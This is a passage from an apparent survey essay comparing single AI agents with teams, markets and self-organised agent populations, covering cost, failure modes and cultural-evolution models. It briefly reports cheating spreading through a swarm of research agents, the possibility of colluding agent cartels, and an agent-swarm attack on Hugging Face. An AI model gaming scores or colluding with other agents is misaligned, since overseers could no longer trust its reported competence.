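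Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, X everything the agents have read, and M the summaries that reach the agent who gives the final answer. Because the summaries come from X, they can't contain more information about Y than X does:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

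This is the data processing inequality from information theory, where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly will therefore do at least as well as one that reads summaries. Tran and Kiela tested models from three families on questions that require linking several facts. Single agents did as well as teams or better when both had the same thinking budget. They also found that faulty budget controls, particularly for Gemini 2.5, and flaws in standard tests can make teams look better than they are.

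Real models don't use long texts perfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive where a single agent handles its material badly. The inequality also covers only information, not the work of using it. The statement of a mathematical problem may already determine whether a theorem is true, but someone still has to find the proof, and the inequality doesn't predict whether one agent or a thousand will find it first.

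*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) tries to reconcile such results with a rival proof that a team's relative advantage keeps growing as a task gets longer. In its model, an agent's chance of failing a step depends on how much text it has to attend to and how much thinking its budget allows. The paper also compares one agent thinking for longer with many separate attempts on the same total budget. Longer thinking eventually stops helping, and so do more attempts, because some failures affect all of them.

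Suppose one attempt fails 20% of the time, and a quarter of those failures are shared by every attempt. Repeated attempts then can't reduce the failure rate below 5%, even if someone always recognises a correct answer. Enough separate attempts will beat a single agent that still fails 8% of the time however long it thinks, but not one that fails only 3% of the time.

Researchers can also measure "the same budget" in different ways. An agent usually rereads its whole record before each action, so one agent doing a long job rereads a lot of text. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, one agent taking 100 steps reads about five million tokens, while ten agents taking ten steps each read only 550,000 in total. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, a company's case for swarms, describes a job in which reading some code once took 2.4 million tokens and an agent's rereading took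 about 297 million more. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which reduces the difference. Even so, a team that does worse than a single agent when researchers count only the tokens spent on thinking can do better when they count the total cost.

Most of the claimed gains shrink or disappear in these comparisons. Tran and Kiela's teams had no advantage on linked facts, and debate had no clear advantage over voting with the same number of answers. Qian and colleagues allowed competing methods as many model calls as their own networks made, and found that majority voting added only 0.9%. That result supports their networks, but the drafts grew so much longer that the networks probably used more computation for the same number of calls.

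The large gain in finance is the most promising result, but it is somewhat uncertain. Orchestrated teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents, yet Kim and colleagues report that the teams had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. These figures can both be right only if the teams used more tokens. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain in finance, and it would make the losses on other tasks look even worse. Some of the gain is probably real, because the agents read different material and combined what they learnt.

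### Paying for speed

Comparisons at equal token budgets leave out time, and saving time is often the reason for using a team. Suppose a team of ten uses 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent, divided evenly among its members. Each member then handles 0.375 times as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could finish in a little over a third of the time. A team of four using the same total could save only about 6% of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord analyses this trade-off between elapsed time and total tokens in *Swarm scaling* (2026).

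In a discussion on the EA Forum, Ord adds that the usual curves for longer thinking stop before a model fills its context window, which for GPT-5.6 Sol is a million tokens. An agent that thinks for longer than that has to condense its earlier notes, and he guesses that extra thinking then helps less. This weakens the objection that only teams lose information to summaries, since a single agent on a very long job does too. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, gives a similar explanation for why single agents drift on long jobs. In its system, planners never write code and workers never plan, so neither has to keep track of both the whole job and every detail.

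In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. If they took three days, a single agent working at the same speed would need about 82 years to do the same amount of work, so nobody is going to test whether one agent could solve the problem with equal effort. A collective could therefore solve problems that are out of reach for one agent in practice, even if the single agent would use fewer tokens. But the announcement doesn't show how many of the 10,000 agents were necessary, or whether 1,000 would have needed only a week longer.

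In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam argues that extra agents mostly provide speed. He finds that gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, falling far below what many models of an AI-driven intelligence explosion assume. He admits that he has less experimental data than he would like, so his extrapolation to a billion agents is shaky, as are the more hopeful ones.

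These measurements may also soon be out of date. Kim and colleagues imposed fixed structures on their teams and used the same instructions throughout, so their results may understate what agents trained to cooperate can do. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for exchanging messages and encourages them to reach objectives together, its researcher Noam Brown said in interviews reported by Understanding AI. Brown had long thought that earlier attempts at cooperation needed too much human guidance. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a writer who teaches managers says he had expected people to design organisations for their agents, but found that the agents were learning to organise the work themselves.

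Understanding AI suggests that swarms of agents may bring a new scaling law, in which adding agents reliably turns more computing power into better results. A few spectacular successes aren't enough to establish this without equal-budget tests of the newly trained agents in these swarms on hard problems.

### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in the records of agent teams and sorts them into three groups. In specification failures, agents ignore the task or their role, repeat finished steps, or don't know when to stop. In failures of alignment between agents, an agent withholds information that another needs, ignores what another has said, or guesses when it should ask. In verification failures, the team stops too early or doesn't check its result properly. Kim and colleagues note that people who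 classified the same records agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Only the failures of alignment require several agents. A single agent can also repeat itself, forget its instructions or skip the final check. The list helps identify what went wrong in a team, but it doesn't show that using a team caused the problem.

Kim and colleagues made such a comparison with four categories of their own. In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents left out something they had already established. Orchestrated teams did so in 8% of cases and also contradicted themselves less. Failures that only a team can have, such as misread messages or two agents claiming the same task, occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. So a simple team can catch some of its members' mistakes without adding many new ones, but a complicated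 structure adds more.

Cemri and colleagues catalogued failures in systems built before companies trained models to work together. That training may well have reduced some of the failures, particularly the ignored messages. But the low consistency reported in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that better checking and coordination hadn't made teams dependable by July 2026. The trouble among Bun's agents that year also suggests that teams weren't yet dependable.

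### Flatter hierarchies and automated firms

Genewein and colleagues expect AI collectives to need fewer levels of management than human firms, and a rough calculation supports this. If an agent can read a million tokens at once and each report has 1,000 tokens, it can take reports from 1,000 subordinates. A million workers would then need one layer of managers below the top, compared with five if each manager had ten subordinates. The chief executive of the flatter firm would also read a million tokens instead of 10,000, though that is still only 0.1% of the billion tokens the workers wrote.

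The available experiments partly support this. When Qian and colleagues compared networks with similar numbers of links, wide ones tended to do better than deep ones, in which drafts sometimes reverted to earlier versions because agents lost track of distant agents. But a rival system in which all the agents reported to one centre often exceeded its context limit with more than 30 agents. Newer models can read far more, so that limit is presumably higher now. A harder problem is that the networks did noticeably worse when one agent had to combine many drafts than when one draft went out to many agents.

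One way round this is to have no chief executive. In the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents posted more than 70,000 messages on a shared message board, or about 58 each, according to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*. Connecting every pair of agents separately would have taken 719,400 channels. Some agents became leaders mostly because of the information they happened to find and share. A board makes it easy to send a message to everyone, but someone still has to read it and decide whether it matters.

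The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for a much more centralised organisation in his essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025). A firm made of AI systems could copy its best workers, and even whole teams, as soon as it found something useful for them to do. Its chief executive could become a vastly larger system that directs copies of itself throughout the firm and absorbs what they learn. Human firms lose much of what they know when employees leave or a new office starts from scratch, and Patel thinks an automated firm could avoid this.

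Copying agents already works, but it mainly adds more agents, and measurements show that this helps only on some tasks. Absorbing what the copies learn is further off. Pathways AI describes today's agents as relying on large collections of text files that software inserts at the right moment, often clumsily. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might one day exchange their internal states directly instead of communicating in text, which could change how coordination overhead grows with team size, but their results don't cover such agents.

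Their tests also give a little evidence against investing so heavily in the chief executive. On web research, orchestrated teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, and this held for models from all three companies. But the teams were tiny and did only one kind of task, and a firm with a million workers needs good direction far more. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Questions about the Future of AI*, Patel himself asks how large the "parallelization penalty" will be when several workers each see part of a problem that one agent could have considered whole.

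## Markets and self-organised populations of agents

An orchestrator that has to read every report is a bottleneck, however much it can read. Markets coordinate far more people than any firm employs, without anyone reading all the reports. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that this is their great advantage, because knowledge about costs and opportunities is scattered among millions of people and no planner could collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why the price rose.

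Agents also differ in ways that an orchestrator may not see. Suppose a cheap agent can do 60% of a batch of tasks at 1 cent each, an expensive one can do 90% at 10 cents each, and their successes are independent. If both can correctly predict which tasks they can do and bid only on those, the owner can give each task to the cheaper bidder. Together they complete 96% of the tasks at an average cost of 4.2 cents, while the expensive agent alone completes 90% at 10 cents. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) prove in *MarketBench* that when agents can predict their own success this accurately, a market does at least as well as always using one agent or always running both.

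The comparison leaves out another simple rule. An owner who can check the results could try the cheap agent first and use the expensive one only after a failure. This also completes 96% of the tasks, at an average cost of 5 cents, without any bids. So bidding should help most when failed attempts are expensive or hard to detect.

### Agents that misjudge themselves

Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether language models can predict their own performance. They gave six models 93 software problems and asked each model to estimate, for each problem, its chance of success and the number of tokens it would use. All six solved between 75% and 81% of the problems, but their average estimated chance of success ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per problem and used about 56,000. Only the two Claude models made better forecasts than always predicting the average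 success rate.

The researchers then had the models bid for 50 of these problems. The market solved 29, while GPT-5.2 working alone under the same conditions solved 24, a difference that could easily be chance. The market could also pass a failed problem to a different model. In a repeat of the experiment, the market solved only 23, compared with 27 when a central model assigned the problems. The market's score fell mainly because Gemini bid aggressively and won work that other models would have done better. When each model saw its own past record before bidding, the market solved 28.

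Identical markets differed by six problems between runs, so these results can't show whether bidding beats central assignment. The models are also nearly a year old, and newer ones may judge themselves more accurately.

### Passing the reward back

Most large jobs take several steps, which makes it hard to decide which agents deserve the reward. In the 1980s the computer scientist John Holland proposed a scheme called the bucket brigade. Each agent buys the unfinished job from the previous one, improves it and sells it on, and only the last agent collects the reward.

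Suppose a working program earns $10. A planner pays $2 for the job, a programmer pays the planner $5 for the plan, and a tester pays the programmer $8 for the code. If the program works, the planner and the programmer each make $3 and the tester makes $2. If it doesn't, the tester loses $8. A tester whose programs work less than 80% of the time will go broke unless it learns to refuse bad code. Once testers refuse bad code, a careless programmer has no buyers, so programmers have a reason to choose plans carefully, and nobody has to calculate what each agent contributed.

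Eric Baum built a learning program on this principle in the 1990s and called it the Hayek machine. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) proposed a version for language models, called an "Economy of Minds", in which members pay their predecessors and can go bankrupt.

### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built such a market. All its agents use the same language model with fixed parameters. They differ in their instructions, which specify when an agent should act and what it should do. Each agent also has a bid and some wealth. The market works as follows:

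1. At each step, every agent checks whether the state of the task meets its conditions for acting. Of those that qualify, the one with the highest bid acts.
2. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays the system.
3. The last agent to act receives the reward for the finished task.
4. Agents pay rent from time to time, and those that run out of money leave the market.
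5. New agents replace them. Some are slightly altered copies of the richest agent, and others are corrected versions of agents that failed.

When a new agent first qualifies to act, it bids slightly more than the highest competing bid, and its bid never changes after that. It therefore wins its first auction, and its earnings determine whether it survives. An agent that bids more than its work is worth loses money on average when it wins.

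Qi and colleagues prove that the surviving bids end up close to the value of the best available agent's work. Their proof assumes that payoffs stay stable and that, whenever bids are too low, a nearly ideal agent has some chance of joining. Much of the difficulty is in writing that agent's instructions, which the proof doesn't address. The proofs also don't rule out cartels. A group of colluding agents can survive, or even become a monopoly, if the group as a whole doesn't lose money.

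In the experiments, every agent in the market had a handicap. Agents doing mathematics could write only short passages, and agents answering financial questions could each use only one of four tools. Qi and colleagues compared the market with complete agents, which had no such limits.

| Task | Market, average | Market, best | Complete agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
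| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% |

The complete agents in finance and science could also improve by sharing experience. The table gives the science agent's average score.

The market's headline result in mathematics, a rise from 15.9% to 57.0% that overtook the complete agent, uses the score from its best run. Someone who trained only one such market would probably have done better with the complete agent. The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so the market's average lead in finance amounts to half a question.

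The market did better on two engineering tasks. In one, agents searched for efficient ways to run calculations on a chip, and the market's solutions scored about 9% better than those of a complete agent using the same model. In the other, agents wrote a program to reduce the cost of moving data between cloud providers. The average cost was 673 with the market's programs, 930 with an established program that evolves code, and 999 with a group of agents that made repeated attempts without a market.

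Most of the benefit may come from rewriting the agents rather than from the auctions. Without auctions, the average finance score fell only from 52.5% to 48.0%. It fell to 33.5% when the market stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0% when it stopped correcting failed ones. These results are only suggestive because the test had 20 questions.

In science, the market even moved some way towards a single capable agent. In one training run, 11 of 40 attempts succeeded, and nine of those relied mainly on the descendants of a single agent that carried out derivations. Over several generations, their instructions grew from four general points to eight specific checks, some of which a separate verifier had previously done. The auctions then selected other agents less often.

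### Competition and copies

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) say in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that the agents in *Economy of Minds* are not really economic actors, because they don't adjust their participation to make a profit. Gemp and colleagues built a market in which each agent has a small neural network that learns how much to bid.

They first simulated a market for translation. Translating directly from French to English cost 50 cents, while going through Spanish cost only 2 cents. When only one agent could buy a given intermediate text, it had no reason to offer more than the minimum. Its suppliers couldn't cover their costs and quit, so their own suppliers lost their buyers and the whole market collapsed. With four competitors for each kind of translation, every bidding method the researchers tried worked.

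Identical agents are the easiest to produce, but they cause a different problem when they compete. If two agents value a job equally, they bid the price up until the winner makes no profit, so an independent owner has little reason to enter the market. A company that owns all the agents could ignore this, but a market among independent owners needs agents that differ.

In a test of research across several separate archives, a market of agents using a small Gemini model succeeded 73.4% of the time. A single agent using the same model succeeded 48.4% of the time, and one using a much stronger model 78.8%. The market cost about three times as much as the small agent and a tenth as much as the strong one. With a different bidding method, the market succeeded only 40% of the time. On questions that require linking several facts, the market and the small agent both scored about 85%, but the market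 cost eight times as much. Both markets also relied on a central model to rate each agent's relevance before the bidding, so they still involved some central planning.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, trained the language models themselves. Three small models with different roles learnt how to act and when to bid. They answered 21% of a set of research questions correctly, against 9% for a single model trained with the same amount of computation. In Minecraft, they earned about twice the single model's reward. When the same trained agents acted in a fixed order instead of bidding, their reward fell from 41.5 to 23.8, so the bidding mattered. But the three models together had three times as many parameters as the single model, and a larger single model might have closed some of the gap.

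Xu and colleagues then increased the population from three agents to twelve by copying each one. With three attempts per world, the share of worlds in which the agents made a stone pickaxe rose from 69% to 94%. This is one of the better results supporting the idea that larger populations help, since the new agents were only copies. But each copy also used computation to bid, so the larger population used more computation overall.

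### Services or a single agent

These experiments suggest that a market can organise agents. Whether advanced AI will take this form also depends on what developers find worth building. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI would grow as a collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. Some services would develop new ones, and the collection could eventually do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, although no part of it would need broad goals.

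Critics objected that integrated agents would outcompete separate services. Every handover between services can lose information, and a system trained as a whole can find solutions that don't fit the way people divided the task. Machine translation, for example, improved greatly when single neural networks replaced chains of separately built components.

Drexler answered that services can be combined behind a general-purpose interface, so customers could get the same range of work without buying a general agent that pursues its own goals. Developers could also test and improve one service at a time. This is a good reply to the claim that only a general agent could be broadly useful, but it is less convincing about efficiency, because customers may still prefer an integrated system if it is cheaper or makes fewer mistakes.

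Qi and colleagues ran a small test of this dispute by adding an agent with all four tools to their finance market. Its numbers grew briefly and then fell back to one, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. Its instructions had become long and general, while those of the specialists had become more precise. But all the agents used the same general model, so the test is stronger evidence for narrow instructions than for narrow systems.

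Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar view to AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety*, arguing that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has it alone. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses have reason to use cheaper, specialised agents. Common communication standards would let these agents find each other and trade skills, with or without a central orchestrator.

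In one proposed example, a patchwork of three agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent finds the company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them. However, this may only be because no single agent was given all the tools. The patchwork would be more impressive if each agent still failed alone when it had every tool.

It might be hard to notice when such a system reaches AGI. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve, across a wide enough range of fields, and for stable groups of agents that communicate heavily. The change could be gradual, or it could come suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. The network might hire people for narrow or physical tasks, and Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided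 the agents set the objectives.

The case for a patchwork arriving first has weakened as single agents have improved. The paper puts most models' limit at software tasks that take people less than three hours. By May 2026 METR, an organisation that measures this limit, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The cost argument still applies, because a business with a simple task has no reason to pay for the best model.

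*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by many of the same researchers, discusses how to design markets for such agents, which it calls sandbox economies. One design choice is how permeable these markets should be, meaning how easily their transactions can affect the human economy. The paper also proposes paying agents for what their work adds to the final result rather than for taking part. The bucket brigade is one way to do this, but it depends on buyers recognising good work before they pay for it.

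### Populations that nobody organised

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and people are supposed only to watch. More than two million agents had registered by the time of *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). Many agents also work for their owners as assistants or programmers. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares them to human programmers who visit a question-and-answer forum alongside their jobs.

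In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them across community boundaries. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examined about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns that appear in human online communities. Attention was very uneven, with the top 10% of posts receiving almost 97% of the upvotes in a study that *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites.

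Agents on Moltbook seem to influence each other's behaviour. But fitting in with a community is different from learning to do a job better, and none of these findings shows agents solving a problem together. Some of their resemblance to people may come from their training data, which includes many human forums. It is also disputed how much people are involved in what the agents post. A better test of learning would be to give agents the same tasks before and after a month on the site, and compare their results with those of similar agents that stayed away.

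Agents with a shared task can also pick up bad habits from one another. Paglieri and colleagues reported in September 2026 that both cheating and opposition to cheating spread through a swarm of research agents. If a trick raises an agent's score, others have a reason to copy it, and the population can appear more competent without solving more problems. The spread of opposition is more encouraging because it suggests that agents can sometimes correct one another without a supervisor.

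Agents can coordinate in large numbers. METR found in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. But the number of participants is a poor measure of a group's ability, because a thousand agents can work together on something that one of them could have done alone.

The small markets are easier to judge because researchers compared them with single agents. Qi and colleagues' handicapped agents did better together than they could have done separately, but that is easy to achieve when each has only one tool or a few sentences to write. Their market clearly beat an agent without these limits, using the same model, on cloud costs, but lost to it on average in mathematics. Gemp and colleagues' markets won one comparison with a single agent using the same model and tied another, and Xu and colleagues' trained agents won all three of theirs.

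*MarketBench* comes closest to testing a group against its best member, because all six of its models could attempt the whole problem. It also gives an idea of how much a group could gain from better coordination. With better tools, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the 50 problems, and a planner that always chose the right model would have solved 42.

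## Knowledge that accumulates across generations

A team or a market combines what its members can do today. Human groups also benefit from what earlier generations left them. An engineer who designs a pump uses steel, algebra and standard screw threads, and she couldn't have invented all of these in one working life. If AI agents can build on each other's work in the same way, a collective could keep getting more capable even if its individual members didn't improve.

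### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that new ideas emerge from many people learning selectively from one another, much as thoughts emerge from many neurons. They reject the common belief that a few geniuses invent things and everyone else copies them. In their account, innovations come from lucky accidents, combinations of existing ideas and small improvements. The rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact with each other, how accurately they copy, and how much the things they copy vary. As evidence that one brain can do little without inherited knowledge, they point to explorers who failed to survive in unfamiliar places because they lacked the know-how that local people had built up.

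*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* notes that solutions can accumulate without anyone knowing why they work, as long as learners tend to copy the better ones. This matters for the idea that a collective could surpass its members, because no member has to be clever enough to understand the whole.

The account also makes it harder to separate a collective's abilities from those of its members. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that a collective brain makes the people in it more capable, and that this helps explain why intelligence test scores have risen so much. An agent with a better library of tools benefits in the same way, so part of what a collective has gained will show up in what one member can do alone.

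### Why numbers might matter

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, put the effect of population size into a formula. Suppose N people differ in a skill, and every learner in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled of them. Copying is hard, so the most common result falls short of the original by α. But results vary with spread β, and a few learners surpass the person they copied, through luck or a successful experiment. Henrich assumes results follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail.

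With this distribution, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The most common result among those who copy the best person is α lower than that person's skill. The long upper tail then puts the average learner 0.577β above the most common result. Adding these up gives the change in average skill per generation:

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if the population N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α/β = 7, the critical population is e^6.423, or about 616. In a smaller population, the best person isn't skilled enough to make up for the skill lost in copying, so the skill decays a little in every generation.

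| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Critical population | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9β | +1.5β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

Henrich devised the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People on the Australian side of the strait had almost all of these and hundreds of more specialised ones. At one site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3:1 seven thousand years ago to 15:1 three thousand years later, and then bone tools disappeared. Henrich estimates that isolation left roughly 800 to 1,000 people learning any given skill. In the model, a fall in the number of learners would make a hard skill decay while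 an easier one kept improving, but more slowly. Tasmanian stone tools did get somewhat better.

The cold climate is a poor explanation for the losses. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived further south and hunted many of the same kinds of animals, but they had bows, nets, sewn clothing and good canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

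The logarithm is the most important part of the formula for anyone hoping to benefit from millions of agents. If α/β is 7, a thousand learners improve by 0.5β per generation, a million by 7.4β and a billion by 14.3β, so going from a million to a billion only about doubles the rate of progress.

Even that may be optimistic. Krist Vaesen's *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) notes that other researchers suspected Henrich's result depended on his choice of distribution. Going from a thousand people to a million raises the best person's lead over the average by 5.4 standard deviations under a Gumbel distribution, but by only 1.6 under a normal distribution. Large numbers therefore help most in work where a few attempts turn out far better than the rest.

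### Laboratory tests

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size in 2013. According to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, 366 male students watched a video on how to draw a simple arrowhead or a complex fishing net. They then played 15 rounds of a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. In each round they drew one of the tools, and the computer calculated how much food it would provide. Between rounds they saw the other players' scores and had 40 seconds to study the steps behind a design.

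The groups of eight and sixteen made the best tools, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. They point out that a larger group is more likely to keep a good net by chance, because it has more players who might succeed. Suppose each player has a 20% chance of still making a good net at the end, whatever the others do. At least one player will then still make one in 36% of pairs and 97% of groups of sixteen, even if nobody learns from anyone else. Andersson and Read argue that more of the larger groups gave up the net than this calculation predicts.

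In *Derex et al. reply*, Derex (2014) stood by the finding that larger groups lost fewer skills and improved them more. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A larger group has more chances to preserve a skill, which is what Henrich's theory relies on, but each member may not learn more than they would in a smaller group.

Another pair of experiments varied how many teachers a learner had. In the first, beginners with an image-editing tool saw the work of either one or five people from the previous generation. Over ten laboratory generations, the learners' work improved steadily with five teachers but didn't improve with one. In the second, the first generation was trained to tie knots, and the skill decayed faster in later generations when learners had one teacher. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five teachers did better than those with one. This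 supports the mechanism in Henrich's model, though one to five teachers is a very small part of the range that matters for AI.

More contact can slow innovation. In another laboratory game, partially connected groups accumulated innovations faster than fully connected groups of the same size. This is probably because when everyone can copy the current leader, they all end up working on the same design and have fewer different ideas to combine.

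### The case from archaeology

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the model and its best-known example. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. They say Tasmanians kept doing harder things, such as weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes. Henrich describes the same canoes as crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming, so the two sides disagree even about how complex the surviving technology was.

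Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies copy the best performer, because field studies suggest that children there learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had calculated that if people copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p, which slows any change but leaves the critical population the same. But if p is zero, the effect of population size disappears. In simulations, Vaesen and colleagues found no link between population and skill when everyone copied a parent or when everyone copied the most common behaviour. They add that a shrinking population could protect a skill by practising it more.

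Their broadest argument is that the prediction usually fails. They found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, such as a risky environment. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. Even those two results could reflect specialisation, because larger societies tend to have full-time blacksmiths and carpenters who get more practice. One of the critics, Mark Collard, had found evidence for the theory a few years earlier. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding peoples and reported that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits.

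*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) defended the 2004 model against this criticism. One reply was already available in that model, where N is the number of people who learn from each other, not the whole population of a tribe. A small tribe in regular contact with its neighbours may have a large N, so a study that uses census figures could miss a real effect. But this reply makes the theory harder to refute, since nobody knows how many people learnt from each other thousands of years ago.

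For AI, the mechanism matters more than the dispute over prehistory. Developers can measure and change how many agents share their work and how accurately the agents copy it.

### When copying is perfect

A computer can copy a file without error. In Henrich's model, α (the average loss in copying) and β (the variation among copies) are then both zero. A single agent is enough to preserve a program or a proof, but a population that only makes perfect copies never improves. To improve, an AI collective needs a source of new variants and a way to tell which are better.

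Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI systems could improve repeatedly, and compare each with a form of human evolution. Improvement through design resembles genetic evolution. An AI system writes better code for its successors or helps design better chips, which changes how much those successors could learn from the same data and computing power. Genetic change in people is slow, but developers can edit a program at any time, so Genewein and colleagues think design changes could matter much more for AI than genetic changes have for people since our species appeared.

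Improvement through reusable artefacts resembles cultural evolution. An artefact here is any output that saves someone effort later, such as a tool, a proof, a simulator or an agent's notes. Agents can look it up when they need it, or developers can train the next model on it. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero improved by training on its own output while its design stayed fixed. It used a neural network to guide a search for good moves, trained the network to choose those moves directly, and then searched again with the better network. It reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by repeating this cycle.

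The third and most speculative route is specialisation. Agents that specialise may do the same work with fewer resources, and the collective can use the savings to run more agents, which makes room for narrower specialities. If each round cut the resources needed for a given amount of work by 10%, the same resources would support almost three times as much work after ten rounds (1/0.9¹⁰). This compounding distinguishes specialisation from simply adding agents to a team. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether specialisation will play a major or a minor role.

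### Evolving programs

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, accumulates artefacts in the form of short programs. A person first supplies a problem, a simple starting program and a function that scores any solution. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a couple of good programs from its store and shows them to a language model, which writes a new version. Because the model sees more than one program, it can combine their ideas.
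2. It runs the new program and scores the result.
3. It discards the program if it fails to run or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise it adds the program to the store, where later rounds can build on it.
4. It keeps several separate populations, called islands, which evolve independently. From time to time it wipes out the weaker half of the islands and restarts them with programs from the stronger ones.

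The islands, like partial contact in the laboratory game, preserve variety. If every new program started from the current leader, the whole population would soon be closely related.

One test problem was to find the largest possible cap set, which is a set of grid points with no three on a line. Each coordinate of the grid has three possible values, and lines wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, the largest cap set that mathematicians had found contained 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The language model often wrote useless programs, but this did little harm because the scoring function rejected them.

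A successor, AlphaEvolve, can edit much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers, one fewer than the best known method. It also sped up some of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by about 1%. This is a small example of AI improving AI, though people still chose the target and decided to use the result.

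Keeping and reusing partial successes contributed something that repeated sampling did not, although a huge number of attempts alone could have produced some of these discoveries. In a test reported in the AlphaEvolve paper, every attempt started from the original program instead of from earlier successes, and the results were worse. The language models themselves learnt nothing, since all the new knowledge was in the store of programs. More agents could fill that store faster, but the method doesn't need them to talk to each other.

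### A tournament of hypotheses

Nobody can score a medical hypothesis by running it on a computer, and a laboratory test may take months. Google's AI Co-Scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, therefore ranks hypotheses in a tournament before they are tested. A scientist states a goal. Agents based on Gemini read the literature and propose hypotheses, while others look for errors and check whether the ideas are new. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes by simulating a debate between scientists. Another agent rewrites and combines the leading hypotheses, and a third summarises common criticisms for the next round.

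The winner of each comparison gains points under the Elo system, which chess players use. If one hypothesis is rated D points above another, its expected chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another has a 76% chance of beating it. The rating predicts which hypothesis Gemini will pick. It predicts which one is true only as far as Gemini's picks do, so a mistaken hypothesis that persuades Gemini can keep winning.

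Laboratory tests gave some independent support to the system's proposals. It proposed existing drugs as new treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. It also suggested targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at some of those targets reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells.

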